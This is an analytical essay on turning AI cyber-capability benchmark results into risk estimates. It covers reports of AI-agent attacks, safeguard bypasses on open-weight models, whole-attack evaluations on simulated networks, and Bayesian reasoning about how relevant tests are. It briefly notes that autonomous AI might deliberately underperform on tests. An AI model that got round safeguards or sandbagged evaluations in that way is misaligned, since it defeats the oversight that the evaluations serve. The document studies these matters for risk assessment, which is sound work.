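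The 2026 reports are more useful for showing what has become possible. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* covers a September report from Google that AI agents had compromised thousands of login credentials in under six hours. The attacker had already broken into an organisation's cloud systems before setting up the agents, so the case is evidence about what agents can do after a break-in. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) covers the Google Threat Intelligence Group's November edition, which describes an AI framework that exploited software flaws without human input. Patches for the flaws already existed, so the framework's success would depend on finding victims who had not installed them.

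Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. CyberScoop reports that one was a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, and that Anthropic thinks AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers had over lone criminals. If that is right, the success rates that risk modellers assign to different levels of attacker should move closer together, though disrupted cases can't show by how much. The broadcaster WDBO describes attempts to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons. These requests are evidence of what people want to do, but they don't provide a success rate for laboratory work.

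A survey of possible victims avoids some of these problems because it includes people who had no incident. Edelman's *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* compared Epoch AI and Ipsos polls from June and September 2026 and found no detectable rise in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident. This is some evidence against a large, general increase over those months, but weak evidence about the ransomware model, because attacks on companies can increase without many adults noticing and the polls' denominator is people, not attempted attacks.

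The polls also came before the wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October, which Lambert (2026) discusses as "Black October" in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*. Disclosures are a poor measure of harm because defenders who find and fix flaws also add to the count.

### Which attackers have which model

A model's test score is relevant to a criminal group's chances only if the group can use that model or one like it. Developers of closed models can refuse requests and ban users, but anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. In *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, Lee and Barry (October 2026) found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about the same on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

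Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores behind this estimate. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the best closed models in October scored 171. They caution that some scores come from only a few tests. AISI's July study compared an earlier model, GLM-5.2, with closed models and found a lag of four months on short tasks and almost seven on simulated networks. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It considers its evidence from the simulated networks weaker because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so the true lags may be a little shorter.

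Safeguards on these models seem to offer little protection. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64–100% of simulated tests, but never defeated those of the protected Claude models they tried. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, but SaferAI got similar results with GLM-5.2, which refused none of its hacking or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Cost is not much of a barrier either. AISI estimates that a long attempt on a simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for the closed models it matched or approached. A report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page found that GLM-5.3 could produce working exploits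 for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each.

The reweighting formula can include access as another condition. Suppose a new closed model would raise the ransomware group's p from 0.6 to 0.8, but safeguards keep the group from getting this help 90% of the time. Then p is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.62, and expected damage is about $106 million a year. Once the group can download an equally capable model without effective safeguards, p rises to 0.8 and expected damage to about $137 million a year. The closed model's score stays the same, so a risk estimate based on it needs a date and an assumption about the lag before such a download becomes available.

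The second figure may be too high, because defenders can use the months before a comparable open model appears to find and fix flaws. Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with it, according to Fasano and colleagues. Organisations that have installed the resulting fixes by the time the open model appears will be harder to attack than when the closed model was tested, but the rest will be easier to attack, since a published fix can help an attacker work out what the flaw was. An analyst would need separate success rates for organisations with and without the fixes, and an estimate of how many of the ransomware group's likely victims have installed them.

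## From single steps to a completed attack

A ransomware attack fails if the criminal group fails at any necessary step, so a risk model needs the probability of getting through the whole sequence. If s₁ to sₙ stand for success at each of n steps, the chain rule of probability gives

P(all steps succeed) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × … × P(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁).

Each factor after the first is the success rate among attempts that have already got that far. Benchmarks usually measure the success rate on one kind of task instead, from a fresh start and averaged over unrelated targets. An analyst who multiplies benchmark rates assumes that success at earlier steps doesn't make the target more likely to be an easy one, and that the attacker starts each step in as good a position as in the test.

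Unless we assume that the steps of an attack are independent, we can infer very little about the whole attack's success rate from the rates for each step. Suppose each of ten steps succeeds 80% of the time. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the time. Without independence, its success rate could be anywhere from 0%, if every attempt fails at some step, to 80%, if the same attempts fail at every step.

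### Steps that succeed together

Independence is unlikely, because a company with old software and careless staff is probably easy to attack at every step. Suppose that the chance of success p is the same for all ten steps at any one company, but varies between companies according to a Beta(4,1) distribution. This distribution puts most companies near 1 and has a mean of 4/5, so tests of a single step across many companies would still give 80%. But the chance of ten successes is the average of p¹⁰, which is much higher than the tenth power of the average:

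E[p¹⁰] = 4/(4 + 10) = 0.29.

The chain rule gives the same answer. The first step succeeds with probability 4/5. Attempts that pass it are more likely to be against easy companies, so the second step succeeds with probability 5/6, and so on, up to 13/14 for the tenth. The product of all ten is 4/14. Anything that helps at several steps, such as a skilled group or a strong AI model, has a similar effect, so multiplying the steps' average success rates gives too low a figure.

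Multiplying the rates can also overestimate the chance of success, because testers often start each task from a clean state. In a real attack, an AI agent works from its own earlier notes, which may contain mistakes, and it may have little time left. Suppose an attack has ten steps, and an agent has a 95% chance of completing the first from a clean start but only a 90% chance of completing each later step, when it continues its own work. Multiplying the clean-start rates gives 0.60, but the true chance of completing all ten steps is 0.37. An analyst who knows only the separate rates can't tell whether their product is too high or too low overall.

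Average accuracy can also overstate how reliably a model repeats a success. Suppose a model answers 97% of questions correctly on a single try. If it always failed the same 3% of questions, it would still answer the other 97% correctly on all five of five tries. If its errors were random, it would answer a question correctly five times in a row only 86% of the time, and 20 times in a row only 54% of the time. An attack that used the same skill 20 times could then fail nearly half the time.

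### Retries, alternative routes and detection

The product also assumes one attempt at each step, whereas attackers can often try again. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. An attacker may also be able to try two routes. If the routes succeed independently with probabilities a and b, the chance that at least one works is a + b − ab (the OR rule).

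Detection limits both. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, ends the whole attack with probability d because somebody notices, and otherwise fails quietly, so that the attacker can try again. With no other limit on attempts, the chance of getting through the step is

p + (1 − p − d)p + (1 − p − d)²p + … = p/(p + d).

Finally, an attacker may notice and repair a mistake. If the attacker repairs a share r of failed steps, each step's chance of success rises from p to p + (1 − p)r. The table applies each formula to ten independent steps with p = 0.8.

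| Assumption about each step | Chance per step | Chance for ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| A second route that works 40% of the time | 0.88 | 0.28 |
| Recovery from half of all failures | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Unlimited attempts, each with a 5% chance of detection | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| Two attempts | 0.96 | 0.66 |

A single retry therefore raises the result sixfold. But retries help less when targets differ. In the Beta example, three attempts at a step all fail at 2.9% of companies, compared with 0.8% if every attempt had an independent 80% chance of success. This is because the failures are concentrated at companies where the next attempt will probably fail too. Similarly, a second route helps less if it relies on the same weakness as the first.

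### The factorisation in SaferAI's network

Murray and colleagues divide each attack into tactics from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that lists 14 general objectives of attackers, such as getting into a network or moving through it. Their experts estimate the chance of success at each relevant tactic as

P(sᵢ | sᵢ₋₁, B),

where B is the benchmark level, and the model multiplies these estimates. Where a tactic can succeed by several techniques, the model uses the OR rule if the attacker can try them all. It has a separate rule, called CHOICE, for cases where the attacker can try only one. With techniques that work 80% and 40% of the time, OR gives 88%. An attacker with one choice would have an 80% chance by picking the better technique and 60% by picking at random.

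The full chain rule conditions each step on all the earlier ones. Murray and colleagues argue that conditioning on the previous tactic is enough, because they assume that an attack fails if any tactic fails. Their argument works if success at one tactic implies success at all the earlier ones, as moving through a network implies having got into it, but not if experts read the question as being about the previous tactic alone. In the Beta example, a step succeeds with probability 5/6 if all we know is that one other step succeeded. Using 5/6 for the last nine steps gives 0.8 × (5/6)⁹, or 0.16, which is closer to the 0.11 we get by assuming independence than to the correct 0.29.

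Conditioning on B accounts for one shared cause of success, the AI's ability. This matters because a better model may help at every step. If the ransomware attack had five steps and AI raised the chance of success at each by a tenth, the chance of the whole attack succeeding would rise by 61%, from 6.4% to 10.3%, and expected damage from $102 million to about $165 million a year. But B contains no information about the company, so it can't account for weak defences that help the attacker at every step.

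Murray and colleagues acknowledge several simplifications:

- They describe the network as "somewhat underparameterized". It gives the chance of a completed attack, but not the chance of success at one tactic given success at any other. An analyst therefore can't use it to update on the news that attackers have reached a late stage.
- An attacker may use one tactic several times, and later uses may be easier because a method that worked once often works again. The experts give a single probability for all uses together.
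- Every tactic either succeeds or fails. The model leaves out partial success, and tactics that help an attack without being necessary.

To save the experts' time, the researchers also didn't ask how AI would change steps with a baseline of at least 85%. This is reasonable for one step, but the omitted effects multiply across steps. If an attack had three steps at 85% and AI made all three certain to succeed, the attack's chance of success would rise by 63% in relative terms.

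The simulation handles one kind of dependence well by taking every estimate in a run from the same expert. Suppose one expert gives a probability of 0.9 for each of ten steps and another gives 0.7. Averaging their estimates for each step and then multiplying across steps gives 0.11, while multiplying each expert's estimates first and then averaging gives 0.19. The second figure is right if either expert may be right about the whole attack.

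### Task length instead of steps

When nobody has a list of steps, an analyst can use the length of the task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an AI agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of failing in each further minute of the task, with minutes measured by how long a person would need. The chance of completing a task of length t is then

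S(t) = 2^(−t/h),

where h is the agent's half-life, which equals its 50% time horizon. Each additional h of length halves the chance of success, and doubling the length squares it. An agent that succeeds at half of one-day tasks would succeed at a quarter of two-day tasks. The model follows from assuming that a task is a long series of small parts, that failing any part fails the task, and that agents rarely recover from mistakes.

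Ord found that this curve fitted METR's early results about as well as the logistic curve METR uses, with one parameter fewer. It implies that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that Ord analysed, reported that 80% horizons were 4–6 times shorter than 50% horizons, so agents failed at short tasks more often than a constant hazard predicts. People also departed from the curve. They completed about half of tasks lasting 1.5 hours and still more than 20% of those lasting 12 hours, for which a constant hazard would predict 0.4%. (Ord gives the prediction as 6.25%, but that is the figure for six hours.)

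Ord dropped the hypothesis of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). Gus Hamilton had fitted a more general curve, the Weibull, in which S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)ᵏ), where S(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t and h is the model's 50% horizon. A k of 1 gives a constant hazard, and a lower k means the hazard falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated k at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. For an attack three times as long as a model's 50% horizon, the chance of success is 12.5% if k is 1 and 26% if k is 0.6.

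But a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose half the tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half ten hours. An agent would complete 72% of one-hour tasks and 25% of ten-hour tasks. A constant hazard fitted to the first figure would predict only 4% for the second, so the hazard seems to fall, although it is constant within every task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves like METR's can't distinguish these explanations, and shows how repeated runs can help. If the hazard is constant within each task, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task, which is 56% of the time in this example. If the hazard falls within tasks, both one-hour runs should succeed less often than one two-hour run.

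Zhao found no sign of a falling hazard in METR's data. For five leading models in an earlier release, double successes were too common even for a constant hazard. This could mean that mistakes accumulate during a task, or that difficulty for AI grows faster than human time. In a later release, the evidence against a constant hazard disappeared for all ten leading models when Zhao used only tasks on which METR had timed people. These results depend on assumptions that can't be checked with the data, such as the independence of repeated runs.

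Lengthening the same task is a more direct test. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared success at different lengths within several families of tasks, using 10,664 runs. Geometric decay, the step-by-step version of a constant hazard, fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success fell sharply around some length, and strong models were nearly perfect below it. Testing such a model only on shorter tasks would not have revealed the drop. The rate of decay also depended almost as much on the kind of task as on the model, so a half-life measured on programming tasks may not apply to an attack.

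### Tests of whole attacks

Researchers can avoid many of these assumptions by testing the whole sequence. *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2025) reports 23 contests between two teams of AI agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4. Each team had 15 minutes to defend its own machine and attack an identical one.

| Stage reached | Teams out of 46 | Share of teams that reached the previous stage |
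|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 13 (28%) | 28% |
| Captured the ordinary user's flag | 6 (13%) | 46% |
| Captured the administrator's flag (full control) | 1 (2%) | 17% |

The last column contains the conditional rates that the chain rule requires. Their product is exactly 1/46, but separate tests of each stage might have given different rates. The short time limit probably explains part of the decline, and people sometimes had to help the agents with a faulty tool.

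The contests also weakly suggest that some machines were easier to break into than others. Both teams got into the other's machine in four of the 23 contests. If each team had an independent 28% chance, we would expect this in about two, though the difference could easily be luck.

AISI's simulated networks involve longer attacks. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and an attack path of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take an expert 20 hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a version of Claude Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. Mythos Preview also completed a second network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. On AISI's six longest single tasks, which take experts more than eight hours each, Mythos Preview succeeded every time and GPT-5.5 nearly every time. Both models therefore often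 failed at longer attacks despite near-perfect results on single tasks, even though these networks have no defenders and the models start with access.

If all 32 steps were equally hard, a model that completes the attack 60% of the time would need a 98.4% success rate per step, and one that completes it 30% of the time would need 96.3%. Testers would need about 900 single-step attempts per model to detect this difference reliably. Ten attempts at the whole attack are also too few to establish which model is better.

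The average number of steps completed can also mislead. NIST found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average and finished it once in ten attempts, while the strongest US models averaged 28.5 steps. If the steps were equally hard, these averages would correspond to completion rates of about 25% and 80%, so two-thirds more progress on average would more than triple the number of completed attacks. Real attack paths also have bottlenecks. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) describes a run in which GPT-5.5 got deep into a defended network but never obtained the credentials it needed for the last part. Across the benchmark's networks, GPT-5.5 scored 31.7% when a success in any of three attempts counted, and 46.3% with more concrete hints. Its single-attempt rate without the more concrete hints could be from 12%, if attempts were independent and tasks equally hard, to 32%,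 if all three attempts always had the same result.

Newer models have done much better on a harder network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company with stronger security and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. With safeguards disabled, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which gives a 95% interval of 74% to 100% for its true success rate. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

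Tests of single skills had not shown such a wide gap between the models. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% on simulated network attacks and 85% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, while GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on both. Multiplying GPT-5.6 Sol's rates would predict a 33% chance of success for an attack with five independent steps of each kind. That is probably too high for Zero Energy because AISI reports that the successful models devised new techniques and built their own tools, which the single challenges did not require.

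Irregular also tested evasion, and the two models scored 51% and 52%. If an attack requires one successful evasion of that difficulty, it can't succeed more than about half the time, however good the model is at everything else. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but nobody was responding to alerts, so perfect results there don't show how often the models would get past a security team. Irregular found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, though its standard for such targets may differ from AISI's.

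A whole-attack test also gives evidence only about the steps it includes. According to Zorz, a configuration mistake let the models reach Zero Energy's internal systems without first breaking into its outward-facing machines. In the ransomware model, the baseline chance of success is 60% for getting in and 6.4% for the whole attack, so an attacker who gets in has about an 11% chance (0.064/0.6) of completing the remaining steps. Results from a network where the attacker starts inside are evidence about that 11%, not about the 60% chance of getting in. If AI raised the 11% to 100%, the attack would succeed 60% of the time and expected damage would reach $960 million a year, even if AI gave no help with the break-in.

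## A complete likelihood and the assumptions it needs

The probability of a score y under each value of p, the attacker's chance of success at a step, depends on the model's ability, the elicitation gap δ, the grader's errors and how closely the test resembles a real attack. Let a be the ability that the attacker can get out of the model, so that the model shows only a − δ in the test, and let g be the grader's error rates. Then

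P(y | p) = ∫∫∫ P(y | a − δ, g) × P(a | p) × P(δ | a) × P(g) da dδ dg.

For a given value of p, the analyst takes each possible ability a, subtracts each possible gap, and calculates the probability of the score under each possible set of grader errors. The likelihood is the average of these probabilities, weighted by how probable each combination of ability, gap and errors is given p. The formula assumes that p affects the score only through a, and that the grader is equally accurate whatever the model's ability.

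| Term | Meaning | Data that can inform it | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(y \| a − δ, g) | Scores of a model that shows a given ability | Many models' results on the same tasks | Whether one number describes ability |
| P(g) | The grader's error rates | Human checks of a sample of answers | Whether the checkers are right |
| P(δ \| a) | Ability that the testers missed | Attempts to get more out of one model | The largest gaps, and future methods |
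| P(a \| p) | Ability that goes with a real success rate | Trials with people, records of attacks | Nearly all of it |

The first term has the best support, but it relies on an assumption that its users know is false, that a single number can capture what a model can do. Ho and colleagues, who estimate a version of this term from benchmark results, acknowledge that no single number does so cleanly. The last term has the weakest support, because so few studies have measured both a score and a real-world outcome. Experts can supply it, but an expert's estimate of p given the score already includes that expert's prior.

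### One node worked through

Suppose that p at one step could be 0.05, 0.2 or 0.5, with prior probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The prior mean is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.14. For simplicity, a single expected pass rate q replaces the average over ability, gap and grader. Its invented values are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 for the three values of p, respectively. If the model solves 24 of 40 tasks, the binomial probability of that score is 6.29 × 10¹⁰ × q²⁴ × (1 − q)¹⁶.

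| p | Prior | Expected pass rate | Probability of 24 out of 40 | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.00006 | 0.00004 | under 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.0572 | 0.0171 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.0518 | 0.0052 | 0.23 |

The posterior mean is 0.2 × 0.77 + 0.5 × 0.23, or about 0.27, nearly double the prior mean. The Bayes factor for p = 0.2 over p = 0.05 is 969, so the lowest value has almost no posterior probability.

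Now suppose there is a 30% chance that the test has nothing to do with this step, in which case every score from 0 to 40 is equally probable whatever p is. Each likelihood becomes

0.7 × binomial probability + 0.3 × 1/41.

The second part is 0.0073 for every p. The three likelihoods are then 0.0074, 0.0473 and 0.0436, and the Bayes factor for 0.2 over 0.05 drops from 969 to 6.4. The mean falls only to 0.23, because a factor of 969 was far more than the analyst needed to dismiss p = 0.05. With the smaller factor, the probability of p = 0.05 rises from almost nothing to 19%, and the other two values stay in nearly the same proportion to each other.

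Changing the pass rates has a larger effect. If the testers elicited less of the model's ability than the analyst had assumed, so that every expected pass rate is 0.10 lower, then 24 out of 40 is the expected score for a model with p = 0.5.

| Assumption | Bayes factor, 0.2 over 0.05 | Bayes factor, 0.5 over 0.2 | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain binomial | 969 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| 30% chance that the test is irrelevant | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.23 |
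| Grader rejects 10% of correct answers | about 2,300 | 5.7 | 0.40 |
| Pass rates 0.10 lower | about 170,000 | 26 | 0.47 |
| Pass rates 0.10 lower and 30% chance of irrelevance | 1.5 | 9.0 | 0.33 |

Every row uses the same score and prior. The assumptions about grading and elicitation matter so much here because a 60% pass rate is halfway between the rates the analyst expects at p = 0.2 and at p = 0.5, so a small shift in those expected rates determines which of the two values of p the score favours.

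### Doubt about relevance caps the evidence

An appendix to *A defense of Columbo* (D'Agostini, 2010), an introduction to probabilistic reasoning, covers evidence that reaches a court through a witness. Suppose a piece of evidence would multiply the odds of guilt by a million if the court saw it directly. If the witness is one-hundredth as likely to report it when it doesn't exist as when it does, the testimony can't multiply the odds by more than 100.

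Doubt about a test works in the same way. If w is the probability that the test is irrelevant, the Bayes factor in favour of any value of p over another can't exceed

1 + [(1 − w)/w] × P(y | p, relevant)/P(y | irrelevant).

With w = 0.3, no score out of 40 could produce a factor above about 14 between any two of the three values. Without the doubt, some scores would produce factors in the trillions.

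A longer test raises this cap if the analyst knows exactly what pass rate to expect from a relevant test. With 400 tasks the cap would then be about 42, because an irrelevant test spreads its probability over 401 scores while a relevant one still concentrates it near the expected pass rate. If the rate at p = 0.5 could instead be anywhere between 0.6 and 0.8 with equal probability, no score can be more than five times as probable on a relevant test as on an irrelevant one. The cap is then 1 + (0.7/0.3) × 5, or about 13, however many tasks there are.

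Adding a second, different test helps more than lengthening the first. If the model also solved 24 of 40 tasks on a second test, and the two tests might be irrelevant for unrelated reasons, each test would give a Bayes factor of 6.4. The two factors would multiply to 41, provided that the scores were independent once p is known.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, apply similar reasoning to claims that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

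P(X) = P(X | A)P(A) + P(X | not A)P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion but has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If the risk would be one in a thousand in that case, the overall risk is about one in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. When p is near 0.2, a small chance of error hardly matters, but a test can't establish that p is one in a billion unless the case for the test's relevance is almost that reliable.

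### More tasks do not settle the question

Statisticians say that data fail to identify a quantity if even unlimited data would not determine its value. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (Gustafson, 2020) separates the parameters that the data depend on from those they don't. The data reveal the first part but leave the analyst's belief about the second part, given the first, unchanged.

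In the worked example, the tester can learn the model's pass rate on tasks of that kind by running them, but not which pass rates go with which values of p. Suppose the analyst is somewhat uncertain about this and gives the pass rate at each p a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.10 around the expected value. After 24 successes in 40 tasks, the mean of p is about 0.25. If the tester ran an unlimited number of tasks and the model passed 60%, the mean would settle at 0.27, still with a 73% probability that p is 0.2 and a 24% probability that it is 0.5.

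A second analyst might think that models which give attackers little help usually pass 50% of the tasks too. A 60% pass rate is then one standard deviation from the expected value under all three hypotheses, so this analyst's mean stays at 0.14. Because both analysts already know the pass rate exactly, more testing of the same kind could never resolve their disagreement.

With 2,400 successes in 4,000 trials, the plain binomial calculation gives a likelihood ratio of about 18,000 to 1 for p = 0.2 over p = 0.5, even though the observed rate of 60% is equally far from the two expected rates. The apparent certainty comes entirely from treating invented rates as exact.

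The score also cannot settle whether the test is relevant. In the version with uncertain pass rates, a 60% pass rate on a test of unlimited length would leave the chance that the test is irrelevant at 30%. A 30% pass rate would reduce that chance to 14%, because the analyst considered 30% the most likely result for a relevant test, but no pass rate would reduce it to zero.

Gustafson found the same pattern in an HIV survey of 787 people, 36 of whom had missing results. Nobody could test whether those 36 resembled the rest. An analyst who gave that assumption a 50% chance would end up giving it 79%, and even an infinitely large survey with the same share of results missing could multiply the odds that it held by at most 3.8. Putting some weight on such an assumption can still be worthwhile. In Gustafson's calculations, doing so reduced the typical error by 16% in settings where the assumption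 held half the time, and increased it by 12% where the assumption never held.

### What it takes to move a node

The change in the mean of p after a score is

posterior mean − prior mean = Cov(p, L)/E(L),

where L is the likelihood at each p, and the covariance and average are taken over the prior. To raise the estimate, the analyst therefore has to assume only that a score like this one is, on the whole, more probable when p is high. Exact pass rates aren't necessary.

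Leaked answers can violate even this modest assumption. If leaks are equally common at every p, they weaken the evidence but don't change its direction. Suppose instead that half of the models with p = 0.05 trained on leaked answers and so passed 60% of the tasks, while none of the more useful models trained on them. A score of 24 would then lower the mean slightly, from 0.14 to 0.13. Something like this could happen if developers of weak models were the most tempted to train on the benchmark.

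A low score lowers the estimate only if a model useful to the attacker would probably have scored higher. With the original pass rates, a score of 12 out of 40 lowers the mean to 0.05, or to 0.06 if the analyst allows a 30% chance that the test is irrelevant to the step. With the same 30% doubt, a score of zero leaves the mean at 0.14. At p = 0.05 the analyst expected about 12 successes, and the probability of none is less than one in a million, so the analyst should conclude that the test almost certainly has no bearing on the step. Refusals can produce a score of zero, as they did when OpenAI's gpt-oss was tested on questions about biological threats before further training.

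Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows that the strength of evidence from a failed red-team campaign can depend heavily on how often the campaign would succeed against acceptable models. If it would succeed against 90% of dangerous models, one failure multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by 9 when the campaign would succeed against 10% of acceptable models, but by only 1.5 when it would succeed against 85%. Kaur also shows that a clean result does not cap harm in actual use unless something links the test prompts to the ones people will send.

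To update the node by a stated amount, the analyst needs numbers for the pass rates at each p and their spread, the gap, the grader's errors, the chance of irrelevance and the prior. Suppose a developer has promised new safeguards if the node's mean exceeds 0.30. If the chance of irrelevance is between 10% and 50%, and the pass rates are between 0 and 0.10 below their original values, a score of 24 gives a mean between 0.20 and 0.42. The analyst can then defend the claim that the score raises the estimate, but not that it raises the mean above 0.30.

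The test may also provide too little evidence for a decision when one mistake would be much worse than the other. In Kaur's example, a regulator considers releasing a dangerous model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and starts with even odds that the model is dangerous. The regulator should then approve release only if the evidence shifts the odds towards safety by a factor of at least 100. With a 30% chance that the 40-task test is irrelevant, the test can shift the odds by a factor of at most 14, so no score could justify approval by itself.

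### Stating the assumptions in public

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose in *Declare and Justify* that regulation require developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations, justify them and submit the justifications to outside experts. For tests of an existing model, they list three assumptions: evaluators have considered all the relevant ways of causing harm, the test tasks are a good measure of the dangerous tasks, and evaluators have drawn out the model's full capabilities. They list seven more for predictions about future models, including that warning signs will appear early enough for developers to stop.

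The second and third assumptions correspond to P(a | p) and P(δ | a). The first is outside the likelihood, because an estimate for one step does not account for a route to harm that is missing from the risk model.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify these three assumptions for misuse by people, because evaluators can consult experts who understand the attackers and can have better access to the model than the attackers do. They see no clear way to justify the assumptions for AI systems that act on their own, since such a system might find routes that people would miss, or might deliberately do badly on tests. They think development should stop if the justifications are inadequate, and they reject any inference beyond the specific tests until somebody has justified the assumptions.

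That last condition is stricter than Bayes' rule requires. Barnett and Thiergart count a task as a valid substitute only if a model that fails it can't succeed at the dangerous one. A likelihood can use a weaker link if the analyst discounts it. In the example, allowing for a 30% chance of irrelevance still left a Bayes factor of 6.4. But a developer could choose a conveniently small discount, and the scores can't show that it is too small, so the outside review matters more under this approach.

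Current disclosures often lack the basic inputs for a likelihood. Kaur looked at nine public documents from AI developers and found only one result with exact counts of both harmful outputs and trials. Kaur proposes a reporting form that includes these counts, the unit of testing, the success rates under both hypotheses and the claim the evidence supports. Laboratories often build reference models known to have a capability, but according to Kaur they almost never publish how often their tests succeed against these models.

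Reviewers could check some of the declared assumptions against past events. Jackson and colleagues suggest giving a risk network only the data available before a known attack campaign and seeing whether it predicts the campaign. One success would be weak evidence for the network, but repeated failures would show that some part of it was wrong.

### The objection of false precision

The posterior mean of 0.23 depends on three invented pass rates and a guess about relevance, but it looks like a measurement. Readers may remember the number and forget where it came from. A developer could also adjust an obscure input until the result fell below a threshold, and this would be harder to notice than an opinion stated plainly.

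But anyone who draws a conclusion from the score makes assumptions about the same quantities. A person who sees 24 out of 40 and leaves the estimate at 0.14 is acting as if the score were about equally probable at every p. A rule that requires safeguards above a certain score also assumes a link between score and harm. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, note that AI companies mostly set thresholds for capability and use them as a proxy for risk, often neglecting the threat landscape. They think this makes safeguards harder to justify and calibrate. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* lists making assumptions explicit as one benefit of building its risk models as networks.

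Epidemiologists have had a similar argument about bias. Greenland (2005), in *Multiple‐bias modelling for analysis of observational data*, notes that conventional results reflect only random error and leave readers to judge other errors informally. Those judgements often understate the uncertainty when the standard errors are small.

*Relaxation Penalties and Priors for Plausible Modeling of Nonidentified Bias Sources* (Greenland, 2010) gives an example from a study of sudden infant death and mothers' use of antibiotics. Treating the mothers' reports as accurate gave a 95% interval of 1.11 to 1.83 for the odds ratio, which suggests a real association. Allowing for plausible errors in the reports widened the interval to 0.37 to 3.42, which is compatible with a large effect in either direction. The first interval was falsely precise because it depended on an unstated assumption of perfect reporting,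 which no informed person would have defended.

The reply is convincing about the assumptions, but it doesn't justify reporting 0.23 to two decimal places. The range of 0.20 to 0.42 summarizes the example better. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) discusses interval probabilities of this kind and statements about the strength of the knowledge behind an assessment, which help decision-makers judge whether to act or gather more data. Jackson and colleagues argue that probability distributions prevent the overconfidence often found in single estimates, but the 18,000 to 1 result from fixed pass rates shows that they do so only if their spread is realistic.

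*Dark Speculation* (2025) raises the deeper difficulty that some of the harmful events relevant to the most advanced AI may be ones nobody has yet imagined, whereas analysts in most regulated fields know which events to count. An analyst can't assign a probability to an event without describing it. The reply about hidden assumptions doesn't answer this objection, because the likelihood for a break-in covers only break-ins. An analyst could add an allowance for unforeseen harm to the total, but the score of 24 out of 40 would be little help in deciding how large to make it.
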